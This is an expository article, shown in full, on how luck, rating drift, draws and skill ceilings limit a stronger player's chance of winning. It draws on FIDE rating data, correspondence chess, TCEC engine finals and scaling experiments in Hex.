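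P(win) = c/2 + (1 − c) / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

As the gap d grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the win probability approaches 1 − c/2. If a coin flip decides one game in five, a 200-point lead gives a 71% chance of winning instead of 76%, and no lead gives more than 90%. In the standard model a weaker player can also win, but the chance shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Jerdee and Newman use "luck" only for the chance of beating even an infinitely good opponent.

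Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017), in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, constructed such a game from a database of more than four million chess results. They replaced a random half of the results with simulated coin flips and called this "50%-chess". They wanted a benchmark for courts, which often have to decide whether a game depends predominantly on chance. By their measure, poker involves about as much skill as chess with three in four results replaced. In 50%-chess, a player who won every game whose result was not replaced would have an expected score of 0.75, the same as a player with a 190-point rating lead in ordinary chess. His probability of winning would be below 0.75, because the simulated flips produce draws as often as the real games did.

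If coin flips decided 4% of games, no player's odds of winning could exceed 49 to 1. The same limit would apply if illness made every player lose one game in fifty. At a rating gap of 100 points, the coin flips would lower the stronger player's chance of winning only from 64.0% to 63.4%. Even with exact ratings, an observer would need around 30,000 games at that gap to detect the difference with much confidence. At a gap of 1,200 points, the coin flips would raise the favourite's chance of losing from one in a thousand to about one in fifty.

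The cap comes from assuming that the coin overrides skill completely. Much of the luck in real games only makes winning harder or easier. A bad hand at cards may cut a favourite's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, and a still better player might raise it to 75%. Similarly, performances in Elo's own model vary at random, but a large enough gap in skill outweighs the variation. Whether luck sets a ceiling below 100% therefore depends on whether some chance events leave the better side no way to recover.

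The rate of upsets in a league doesn't by itself show how far luck limits a stronger team's chance of winning. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) models sports leagues by assuming that the weaker team has the same probability q of winning any game, however large the difference between the teams. In the long run, no team can then win more than a share 1 − q of its games. The researchers found that a q of 0.41 matched a century of season tables from Major League Baseball. This doesn't establish 59% as the largest share of games any conceivable team could win, because professional baseball teams are close in strength and would produce many upsets even if luck never overrode skill.

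Luck can even raise a stronger side's chance of winning where the rules favour a draw. A perfect player wins 33% of games against the opponent in the earlier table who makes a losing mistake in 33% of games. If coin flips decided a fifth of the games, with no draws among them, the perfect player would win half of those, and his overall chance of winning would rise to 36%. He would also lose 10% of games, up from none.

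### One contest or many

Playing more games can make a small advantage reliable. Suppose one player wins 55% of games, there are no draws, and the games are independent. He wins an 11-game match about 63% of the time, a 101-game match about 84% of the time and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time.

A player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins an average of 55.55 games out of 101, about five more than half. The standard deviation is also about five games, so he loses the match only if he does about one standard deviation worse than average, and he wins it about 84% of the time. His average lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so halving his advantage quadruples the number of games needed. With a 51% chance per game, he needs about 2,500 games to have the same 84% chance of winning the match.

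Playing more games also reduces the effect of the coin-flip cap if each game has a separate coin flip. In 50%-chess without draws, a perfect player wins a single game 75% of the time but an 11-game match about 97% of the time. When the skill gap is smaller, matches may need to be far longer. Duersch and colleagues cite simulations in which a poker player from the top 1% needed about 1,500 hands to have a 75% chance of being ahead of one from the bottom 1%.

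When most games are drawn, a match also has to be long for the stronger player to be likely to win it. In 2018 all 12 regular games of the world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana ended in draws. In the correspondence example, the stronger player wins a single game 4.4% of the time but is ahead after 100 games about 86% of the time. Edwards notes that chess players in the early nineteenth century often treated a draw as inconclusive and played again until somebody won. Under that rule, the stronger player's chance of winning would rise from 4.4% to 76% and the weaker player's from 1.4% to 24%, so the strength gap would have the same effect as it would without draws. Getting a result would take 17 games on average.

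Playing more games averages out only what varies from game to game. It doesn't average out the effect of an illness that lasts the whole match. Similarly, if a single coin toss decides the whole match in a share c of cases, the stronger side's chance of winning can't exceed 1 − c/2, however many games are played. A longer match also gives the weaker side time to find a weakness in its opponent and exploit it repeatedly, after which the 55% figure no longer holds.

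The favourite's chance of finishing first also depends on how results are combined. A league adds them up, so a favourite can lose several games and still win the title, but a single defeat eliminates it from a knockout tournament. In Ben-Naim and colleagues' model with q at one quarter, the best of 16 teams has to win four games in a row and takes the title only 32% of the time. The worst team wins one tournament in 256. The worst team's chance generally falls slowly as the field of a knockout grows, but exponentially in a league where everyone plays everyone. More contests make a favourite less likely to succeed if it has to win all of them. Someone with a 99% chance of winning each contest wins 100 in a row only 37% of the time.

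A 55% favourite still loses a one-off contest 45% of the time. The 84% chance applies to the 101-game match, where later wins can make up for earlier defeats. Data on thousands of similar contests may show that 55% is the right forecast, but they don't raise the figure. A single contest can still be highly predictable if it contains many separate tests of skill and no early failure is final. For example, if an election were decided by 101 independent debates, each worth one point, a candidate with a 55% chance of winning each debate would have an 84% chance of winning the election.

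## Records of human play in chess and other games

FIDE keeps the results of millions of rated chess games, which show how often favourites win. In 2015 Otto Milvang, who wrote FIDE's paper on simulating tournaments, found that results did not follow FIDE's official table of expected scores. Later analyses show that favourites score less than their ratings predict, and that the shortfall grew for more than a decade.

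### Favourites fall short of the formula

Much of the evidence comes from Jeff Sonas, a statistical consultant who has advised FIDE on its ratings for about fifteen years. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) looked at all standard rated games from the previous five years and found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68%, while the logistic formula predicts 76%. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) estimated 70% for the same lead in games with an average rating of 2000. Very large gaps are rarer, and Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports that Sonas counted 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents below 2000. The last column of the table shows the gap at which the logistic formula would predict the actual score.

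| Listed gap | Games | Formula | Actual score | Gap matching the actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All standard games | 0.76 | 0.68 | 131 |
| 200 | Average rating 2000, 2015–2020 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 150 |
| 400 | Players near 1400 against players near 1000 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 252 |
| 500 | All standard games | 0.95 | 0.85 | 301 |
| Over 600 | 2600–2799 against below 2000, 2022–2023 | Over 0.969 | 0.965 | 575 |

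For rating gaps of up to 500 points, favourites score about what the formula gives for a gap 60% to 75% as large. Their scores keep rising as the gap widens, with no sign of levelling off.

The 199 games are harder to interpret. The favourites dropped seven points, which could mean seven losses or fourteen draws. If every rating gap had been 800 points, the formula would have predicted that they would drop about two. The extra five points might reflect a real limit on how reliably a grandmaster beats an amateur, or they might come from a few opponents who were much better than their ratings.

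A longer record suggests that the second explanation, a change in what the ratings mean, is more likely. In games with a rating gap of 412 points or more, favourites rated 2400 to 2799 scored over 95% in 2010 and 2011, 94.2% in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1% in 2022 and 2023. A fixed amount of luck or a fixed skill ceiling can't explain this decline, because the rules of chess did not change in weaker players' favour over those years.

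### How the ratings drifted apart

Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, after first describing the favourites as underperforming and then suspecting the table of expected scores. Players rated from 1500 to 1700 scored less than predicted against weaker opponents and more than predicted against stronger ones, so the group as a whole was neither overrated nor underrated. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated from 1000 to 2200 performed as if their ratings spanned only about 720 points instead of 1200.

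He also found that changing the table would not help, probably because ratings adjust to whatever curve the federation uses. A flatter curve would give favourites more points for each win, so they would pull further ahead on the list.

Sonas traced most of the problem to players' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players started between 1600 and 1899. Some started too low and took points from established players, while others started too high and lost points to them, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Later, the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, where newcomers were most underrated. These newcomers took points from their opponents, who became slightly underrated and then took points from others. The number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, although the number rated below 1800 grew greatly.

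Elo's rule corrects such errors only once ratings settle, and the steady arrival of underrated newcomers kept FIDE's from settling.

The compression of March 2024 applied one formula to everyone below 2000:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

The compression shrank every gap between two players rated below 2000 to 60% of its former size. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's first results, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. Sonas tested these changes by recalculating ratings as if FIDE had introduced them in January 2022, using the games people played over the next two years. The changes removed about two-thirds of the shortfall. Most of the rest remained because the compression did not change ratings above 2000.

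Milvang later took 7.67 million games from January 2016 to April 2023 and corrected each rating below 2000 by multiplying its distance from 2000 by a factor that fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the period. In games where the players' ratings averaged 2000, his counts imply that favourites with a corrected lead of 200 points scored about 0.74, and those with a lead of 400 about 0.90. The formula gives 0.76 and 0.91. This agreement isn't an independent test, because he chose the correction to make old games representative of the new ratings, but it shows that one logistic curve can describe human results fairly well up to 400 points once the ratings are corrected.

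FIDE's paper says that scores should match the table after the compression, but that is the reform's aim rather than a measured result. In June 2025, vladchess reported in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that the average rating was still falling by about a point a month. About 3,500 players were joining the list each month, many of them near the bottom, which would lower the average even if every rating were accurate.

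### An 1845 player who beat masters

Comparing ratings with the moves players choose avoids the circularity of testing ratings against results. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, measures how often players choose the move that a strong engine ranks first. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), he reported that this share rises almost in a straight line with rating from 2000 upwards, but that players below 2000 do better than the line predicts. Extending the line downwards puts players listed at 1000 close to 1400. A related measure, which also gives credit for the engine's second and third choices, puts them at about 1335. Regan considered the size of the correction needed at the bottom of the list open to debate, somewhere between 200 and 400 points.

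A single rating can greatly understate a player's strength, as in a case Regan described. In the summer of 2023, Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player rated 1845, won games in Europe against master-level opponents, and some observers suspected cheating. Regan replied that her rating was badly out of date because she had kept improving during the pandemic, while rated play in India had almost stopped. His formula for such cases estimated her rating at 2398, and a version that allows for slower average improvement among teenage women estimated it at 2224. Against a 2400-rated master, a player's expected score is 0.04 at a true strength of 1845, 0.27 at 2224 and 0.50 at 2398.

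One objection is that her rating had fallen slightly over ten FIDE updates between December 2021 and June 2023, but Regan pointed out that all those games took place in India. A player who is 400 points underrated will stay that way if her opponents are underrated by the same amount. His formula also worked for whole tournaments. At two large opens that July, in Astana and Biel, it raised the ratings of more than half the players, by an average of over 200 points. The corrected average for each field came within 25 points of the strength Regan estimated from the players' moves.

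Similar gaps exist between countries. Ghita analysed nearly 200,000 international games from 2025 in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, an article that promotes his book. He found that Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings and Swiss players 64 points below. If both figures are right, a Vietnamese player should score about 72% against a Swiss player with the same rating. Players who travel abroad may be unusually ambitious, so the estimates may not apply to everyone at home. But more than 80% of rated games are between players from the same country, so ratings in different countries can easily drift apart.

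Some shortfall would remain even in a well-run system. Ratings are estimates, and players at the top of a list are there partly because of good recent results, so the listed gap between two players tends to be larger than the true gap. Regan judged that the discrepancy remaining in Sonas's simulations was about the size that Glickman's work on uncertain ratings predicts.

All of this gives forecasters reason to trust a listed rating gap less, but it casts much less doubt on the link between skill and results. Sarayu's wins were astonishing for an 1845 player but fairly ordinary for a 2398 player, so they shouldn't be taken as evidence of luck in chess.

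### Engines deviate the other way

The shortfall is smaller among stronger players. Berg analysed about 2.1 million games played since 1990 between players rated at least 2000 in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, published in the statistics magazine *CHANCE*. White scored 0.041 more per game than the formula predicts, equivalent to about 35 rating points. This advantage shrank as White's rating lead grew and was gone at a lead of 417 points.

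Underdogs with White did better than the average bonus for White would suggest. For a 2400 player with White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872, Berg's model raises the expected score from 0.06 to 0.15, which is what ratings alone would predict for a 2573 player. Carlsen is still a strong favourite. Berg warned that the estimate may be less accurate for a player at the edge of the data.

Berg repeated the analysis on nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900. White's bonus was similar, at about 39 points, but the effect of the rating gap was reversed. A program rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 performs as if it were rated 119 points higher, which raises its expected score from 0.76 to about 0.86.

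Berg did not explain the reversal. A given version of a program doesn't improve between games, so its rating can't go out of date as Sarayu's did. That would explain favourites scoring as the formula predicts, but not scoring higher. Their higher scores mean that the listed gaps between programs are too small for this formula, perhaps because of how the rating list is calculated. A 200-point gap between two engines therefore implies a different expected score from a 200-point gap between two club players, and a forecast that links human ratings to engine ratings will contain both errors.

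### Draws, colour and better preparation

The draw rate varies with rating and colour. Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted separate probabilities for wins, draws and losses to 2.9 million games from March 2015 to February 2020. The table shows their estimates for a player with a 200-point lead.

| Average rating of the two players | Favourite's colour | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | White | 60% | 21% | 19% |
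| 1700 | Black | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| 2000 | White | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| 2000 | Black | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 2300 | White | 62% | 26% | 11% |
| 2300 | Black | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Stronger favourites lose less often but hardly win more often, because draws replace losses. The draw rate between equally rated players rises from 27% at a rating of 1700 to 40% at 2300. Milvang found a similar rise across all games in his corrected data, from 22% when the two players' ratings averaged 1800 to 40% when they averaged 2400. Over the same range, White's advantage grew from 19 to 36 rating points.

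Draws have also become more common at every level. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's full data set covers 3.9 million games of classical chess, the slow form of the game, up to November 2023. About 24% were drawn before the pandemic and 28% after it. Players' ratings hardly changed or, if anything, fell slightly, which should have meant fewer draws. The rise was just as large when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing can't explain most of it.

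The study's proposed explanation is better engines. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network and was roughly 130 points stronger than its predecessor. It ran on an ordinary laptop, so players at every level could use it to prepare. Ratings are relative, so they don't change if everyone improves together. By the study's estimate, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic produced results like those of a player rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 produced results like those of a player rated 1906.

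After the pandemic, in games with an average rating of 2000 and a 200-point gap, the stronger player's chance of winning fell by 5.2 percentage points, while draws rose by 4.7 points and losses by 0.5. The stronger player's expected score fell from 0.703 to 0.674. Among pairs who met both before and after the pandemic, it fell by only about 0.006, although draws rose just as much. This suggests that much of the fall in expected score came from changes in who was playing or from drifting ratings, while the extra draws came from a change in how people play.

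The argument that engines were the cause depends on timing. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no data on moves, preparation or engine use, and the new Stockfish was released during the pandemic, when much of chess also moved online. If players improved at home while their ratings stayed the same, as Regan describes, the pattern would look much the same. Under either explanation, both sides improved, which made outright wins rarer for the stronger player but left the ranking of players almost unchanged.

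### Comparing games by the spread of ratings

Chess results show very large differences in strength between players. To compare chess with other games, Duersch and colleagues fitted Elo ratings separately to each game and measured how widely the players' ratings spread. They started every player at zero and chose the value of K, the step size in Elo's rule, that gave the most accurate forecasts.

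In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best K is close to zero and ratings barely change. When the researchers replaced every result in three of their data sets with a coin flip, the standard deviation of the ratings was below 0.6 points. Where skill matters, the ratings of good and bad players move apart.

The table gives the standard deviation for players with at least 25 matches. It also shows how a player one standard deviation better than his opponent would do, and how many matches he would need for a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. The percentages are expected scores for chess and for 50%-chess, a benchmark in which coin flips decide half the matches.

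| Game | Spread of ratings | Win chance, one standard deviation better | Win chance, 99th percentile against 1st | Matches needed for 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 79.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 68.6% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 66.9% | 105 |
| Yahtzee, two players | 21 | 53% | 65.5% | 127 |

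The top and bottom of the table are far apart. A single game of Go is usually enough to identify the better player, while it takes about a hundred matches to do so for two poker players a standard deviation apart. Each poker match was a tournament in which two people paid $3.50 each and played hand after hand until one had all the chips, so the luck of individual hands had partly averaged out. The better player's advantage in a single hand would be smaller still.

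Elo ratings can predict a higher score than a game allows. In 50%-chess, the fitted ratings give a player at the 99th percentile a 79.4% chance against one at the 1st, but coin flips decide half the games, so nobody's expected score can exceed 75%. Elo's formula has no such cap, so it turns a moderate advantage in ordinary games into an impossible one in lopsided games. Duersch and colleagues noted the problem, and their estimate fell to 72.4% when they added the cap to the formula. Nobody knows the cap for real games in advance, so the same error could go unnoticed there.

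### What a narrow spread can mean

The spread of ratings depends on both the players and the game. Duersch and colleagues acknowledged that their method would class chess as a game of chance if every player were equally good. Their Go results came from a public website and their chess results from a tournament database, so the higher figure for Go may only reflect a wider range of skill among the players sampled. Draws also narrow the spread of chess ratings, and Go has almost no draws.

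The results also depend on which players are counted. When everyone is included, the rating spread in two-player poker falls from 23 to 6 and the number of matches needed rises from 105 to 1,471. When only people who played at least 100 matches are included, the spread rises to 31 and the number of matches falls to 59. People who play only a few times stay close to the starting rating, so including them makes the field look more equal than it is. For chess, the number of matches stays between three and five in every case. The ranking of the games changes little, so it is much more reliable than any one estimate of the number of poker matches needed.

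A narrow spread of ratings can also have causes other than luck. Careful adults playing tic-tac-toe would all have the same rating, just as they would if they flipped coins. In Yahtzee, the better player barely had an edge even though the gaming site gave both players the same sequence of dice rolls. Some luck remained because nobody knew which dice were coming, but the site's players may also have been about equally good, or most of them may have been close to the best anyone can do.

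The spread therefore measures how much the players in the data differ in ways that affect results. It doesn't directly estimate how a player far better than all of them would do. Chess matches poker's spread when about three-quarters of its results are replaced by coin flips, which limits any player's expected score to 62.5%. Real poker has no such built-in limit, and the table's estimate for a player at the top of the field against one at the bottom is already higher, at 66.9%.

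Some people make a living from poker despite these odds. They play a huge number of matches, often several at once, and they choose their opponents. The average rating difference between two opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in two-player poker, compared with 0.66 in chess. The difference is larger in poker because strong players look for weak ones, and some buy data to find them. Chess players have far less opportunity to do this because tournament organisers usually pair them with opponents of similar strength.

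## Draws among top engines and in correspondence chess

Draws between evenly matched chess players become more common as playing strength rises, and this trend continues far beyond the human level. When top engines play long games from the normal starting position, close to nine in ten end in draws. The share is even higher in top-level correspondence chess, where players consult engines.

### Why better players draw more

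Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, wins become rarer as players make fewer losing mistakes. Chess also has a wide drawing margin. A player who is a pawn down can often trade pieces until too little remains to force checkmate, or set up a fortress that the extra material can't break. Engines evaluate positions in pawns, and TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, puts White's starting advantage at 0.15 to 0.20. The openings for its 2025 final gave one side an advantage of about 1.00, which Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes as the edge between a win and a draw. Evaluations from different engine versions aren't strictly comparable, but White seems to start with only a fraction of the advantage needed to win.

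A simple model shows that the draw rate rises quickly as players' errors shrink, even if they play no more cautiously. Suppose the small errors of two equal players leave one of them with a net advantage, which varies from game to game along a bell curve centred on zero, and an advantage of more than one pawn wins. If the standard deviation is two pawns, 38% of games are drawn. If both players halve their errors, the standard deviation falls to one pawn and the draw rate rises to 68%. Halving the errors again raises the draw rate to 95%. The Spectator likewise attributes the increase in draws in world championship matches to skill rather than style. One early 20-game match had a winner in 75% of its games, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five matches.

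In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues removed any difference in skill by having AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns games through self-play, play against itself. It played 10,000 games at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. For variety, it chose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring the ones it rated highly. The researchers then trained a separate version for each of nine variants of the rules and repeated the test. The table shows normal chess and three of the variants.

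| Rules | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

All ten sets of rules produced more draws at the slower speed. Counting stalemate as a win removes a well-known way for the defender to escape defeat, but it lowered the draw rate at one minute a move by less than a percentage point, so most of the drawing margin must come from elsewhere. The draw rate also depends heavily on who is playing. In the first no-castling tournament between people, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, compared with about 3% when AlphaZero played itself under those rules at one minute a move.

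Draws in self-play are imperfect evidence of accurate play because a program tends to overlook the same things on both sides of the board. Some of these draws may contain a losing mistake that the other side failed to exploit.

### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence players can take days or weeks over a move, and in most events they may use engines and databases. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, analysed 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between players whose ratings differed by 50 points. The log-odds of a draw (the logarithm of the ratio of draws to decisive games) rose almost linearly with the players' average rating and levelled off slightly at the top, where about 95% of games ended in draws. Glickman's explanation is that engines now make it extremely hard to gain a meaningful advantage against near-optimal moves.

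The world championship finals follow the same trend. CCLA, an American correspondence league, lists 75% draws in the 25th final, 88% in the 27th and 93% in the 30th. According to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, the champion of the 29th won three games, drew thirteen and finished half a point ahead of players with two wins.

The draw rate then fell to 89% in the 31st final and 87.5% in the 32nd, but one player lost 13 of his 16 games in the 32nd. About 97% of the games without him were draws. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of his losses through Stockfish, found the final positions even and suspected special circumstances. Edwards, who won the 32nd final, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that winning at the highest level had become very difficult, although it had still been possible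 to overcome the software two years earlier. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws in the next final as of November 2023. Someone replied that the only win might come from a player copying a move wrongly.

When players rarely make losing moves, a larger share of the remaining wins comes from causes such as clerical slips, illness and missed deadlines. Engines also lose for reasons other than bad moves, as when the runner-up in the 2025 TCEC final ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025).

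The draw rate in correspondence chess depends on how evenly matched the players are as well as on how well they play. Most of the finalists consult the same few programs, so they probably differ little in strength. A much better player would win more often than they do, but these results don't show how much more often.

### Openings that favour one side

TCEC's organisers want fewer draws, both because audiences find them dull and for a statistical reason. If 95 games out of 100 are draws and the champion wins the other five by three to two, the result is no evidence that it is stronger, since even with two identical engines, one would have to win at least three of the five. TCEC therefore starts games from prepared openings that favour one side, and each engine plays each opening once with White and once with Black.

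A win from an opening that favours one side means less than an ordinary win, because the organisers may have supplied most of the advantage. If both engines win with the better side, the pair of games is tied, as it would be after two draws. An engine usually outscores its opponent by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one, so the match measures how well each engine wins favourable positions and avoids losing unfavourable ones.

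Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every final Stockfish has won. The table gives a selection, all from 100-game matches. Leela is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5% |
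| 19 (2020) | Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 | 54.5% |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52% |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5% |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59% |

Draws fell by more than half while the engines were getting stronger, almost certainly because the organisers chose more lopsided openings. Stockfish and its opponents both won more games, so Stockfish's score changed far less than the draw rate. TCEC had published a target of 65% to 80% draws for the final.

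In Season 19, even with chosen openings, 73 games ended in draws and Stockfish won the rest 18–9. If the engines were equal and every game independent, Stockfish would get at least 18 of the 27 wins about 6% of the time. But *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes five openings in which each engine won once. These games cancel out, leaving a score of 13–4, and Stockfish would do at least that well against an equal engine only about 2.5% of the time. The evidence that Stockfish was stronger is therefore better than the 18–9 score suggests, though its lead was only about 31 rating points.

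The match was level as late as game 51, and Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced. The next season gave a clearer test because the organisers arranged the openings in ascending order of bias. According to Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Stockfish and Leela won five games each in the first 70, and then Stockfish won nine of the last 30 and lost three. Its measured rating lead was zero over the first 70 games and about 70 points over the last 30. With only twelve decisive games in those last 30, Stockfish would win at least nine of them about 7% of the time if the engines were equal, but the same pattern in two successive finals makes chance less likely.

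### How a rating lead shrinks

The one-pawn model explains why the openings matter so much. In each row of the next table, the stronger player's average lead in pawns is one-fifth of the standard deviation. Without draws, the stronger player would win 58% of games, which corresponds to a rating lead of 56 points. The table shows the rating lead that an Elo calculation would give from the actual scores.

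| Standard deviation of the net advantage | Measured lead, balanced start | Measured lead, openings worth one pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pawns | 49 | 45 |
| 1 pawn | 34 | 31 |
| ½ pawn | 8 | 28 |

The opening hardly affects the measurement when play is rough. As play becomes accurate, the stronger player's lead from balanced positions nearly disappears, because neither side gets a whole pawn ahead. If the opening is worth one pawn to one side, that side wins about half the time however accurate the players are, so a small difference in skill still changes results. In the last row, the lead would reach twice its standard error after about 400 games from balanced positions, but after only about 160 from the biased ones.

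The measured lead in biased openings also has a limit. A player who won every game with the better side and drew every game with the worse one would score 75%, equivalent to a lead of 191 points. A higher score would require winning some games with the worse side.

Around 2016, in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess* on a computer-chess forum, Laskos tested Stockfish 7 against a newer version that was about 120 rating points stronger in ordinary games. They played 1,000 games from very evenly balanced endgames. The newer version won 8, lost 4 and drew 988, which reduced its lead to 1.4 points. Laskos also tested the newer version against an early release of Zurichess, a program he placed at the level of a strong amateur. Stockfish won 297 games, lost one and drew 702, a lead of only 106 points despite the much larger difference in strength.

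Another forum member, Sven, objected that the two versions of Stockfish might be much closer in strength in endgames than in whole games. That could well explain some of the shrinkage, but not all of it, because the match with Zurichess shows that about 30% of the positions were hard enough for an amateur-level program to lose, while Stockfish 7 lost fewer than 1% of its games.

Longer thinking time has a similar effect. Laskos asserted that one engine's superiority over another shrinks as both get more time, but gave no figures. Tomašev and colleagues' results test this indirectly, since moving first is a fixed advantage. White's score was worth about 13 rating points at one second a move and 5 or 6 at one minute a move.

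A gap on an engine rating list therefore depends on the speed of the games and the choice of openings. *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (2025) put Stockfish four points above Reckless at Fischer Random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in shuffled positions. A few months later, Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the TCEC final, which corresponds to a 63-point rating gap. The comparison is loose because the engine versions and rules differed as well as the openings, but neither number can be the gap between the two programs in every kind of chess.

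### How close engines are to perfect play

Computers have solved some simpler games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and in 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello. Nobody has solved chess, which has many orders of magnitude more positions than either game. But tables of perfect play exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

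These tables make it possible to measure mistakes directly. Laskos tested programs of the time on five-piece endgames against an opponent that used the tables. Stockfish failed to hold 2 of 1,000 drawn positions and failed to win 87 of 1,000 won ones. Zurichess failed to hold 72 and failed to win 524. Both programs were much more reliable at holding draws than at winning won positions. Draws also occur when an engine fails to win a won position, so a high draw rate between engines isn't proof of perfect play.

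Laskos estimated that the engines of that period were 400 to 800 points below a player who never loses. He put a program that moves at random at the bottom of the scale, and rated it through a chain of programs that played random moves 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on. He estimated the top from the shrinking gains that came with each increase in search time. Uri Blass, another forum member, thought the random player's rating was too high. Sven raised the more serious objection that engines skip most lines of play to save time, so extra searching may approach the limit of that method without approaching perfect chess. Later progress supports Sven, since Stockfish gained about 130 points in 2020 mainly by evaluating positions in a new way.

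A skill ceiling is easier to see in the board game Hex because perfect players exist for small boards. Two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board, and one always succeeds, so there are no draws. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models with varying amounts of computing power on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Saved versions of the models played 1,024 games against each other, half with each colour. Jones set the rating of MoHex, which plays perfectly on these boards, to zero and rated every other player relative to it.

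At first, extra computing power left the models near the level of random play. Then their ratings climbed by about 500 points for every tenfold increase. In this range, the odds that one model beats another are

odds = (C₁ / C₂)^1.25

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train them. The exponent is 500 divided by the 400 in Elo's formula. Twice the computing power gives odds of 2.4 to 1, or a win probability of 70%, close to the two-thirds that Jones quotes. Ten times as much gives odds of 18 to 1. Jones noticed that this resembles a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. In that toy model, twice the computing power would win exactly two-thirds of the time.

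Playing strength stopped rising when the best models matched MoHex. A model that had reached perfect play gained nothing from more training, and two such models would split their games evenly even if one had used a hundred times as much computing power as the other. On a 9×9 board, reaching perfect play took a little under three hours on one graphics card. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed by seven, so a fairly small change in the game can greatly change how much is needed to reach the skill ceiling.

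*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and checked it against a perfect solver. Games against the solver gave reliable ratings only for agents near its strength. To rate weaker agents, the researchers also used versions of the solver that sometimes chose inferior moves.

In chess, a player can make small mistakes and still draw, which hides differences in skill much earlier than in Hex. Two chess engines that draw 95% of their games might be close to perfect, or they might both make many small errors that rarely add up to a loss. Hex has no draws, so a model with more computing power keeps winning more often until its opponent is nearly perfect.

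Engines still misjudge some positions. Stockfish struggles with fortresses, and *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* adds that Leela does no better. A commenter there explained that Stockfish's developers test every change through games between versions of the program, and that fortress detection has not strengthened the program enough to justify the added complexity. A rare fault that two versions share seldom decides a game between them, so ratings based on such games can understate how far both are from perfect play.

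Sadler describes a similar case from the Season 20 final. Stockfish rated Black's position in one opening as defensible until it had searched very deeply, while AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 77%. White won both games. Later in the match, Leela made a king move that brought it much closer to losing, and Sadler found that Leela chose the same move however deeply it searched.

### Draws with each other, wins against people

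These faults and the high draw rate matter little when an engine plays a person. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the highest human rating, Carlsen's, at 2882. The logistic formula gives an expected score of 0.99 for that gap, so even a perfect player rated hundreds of points above Stockfish could gain at most about one more point in a hundred games against Carlsen at his peak. The formula may be wrong for so large a gap, but the room for improvement is clearly small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise argues that engines might keep improving over many orders of magnitude of computing power, although they became strong enough to beat any human long ago.

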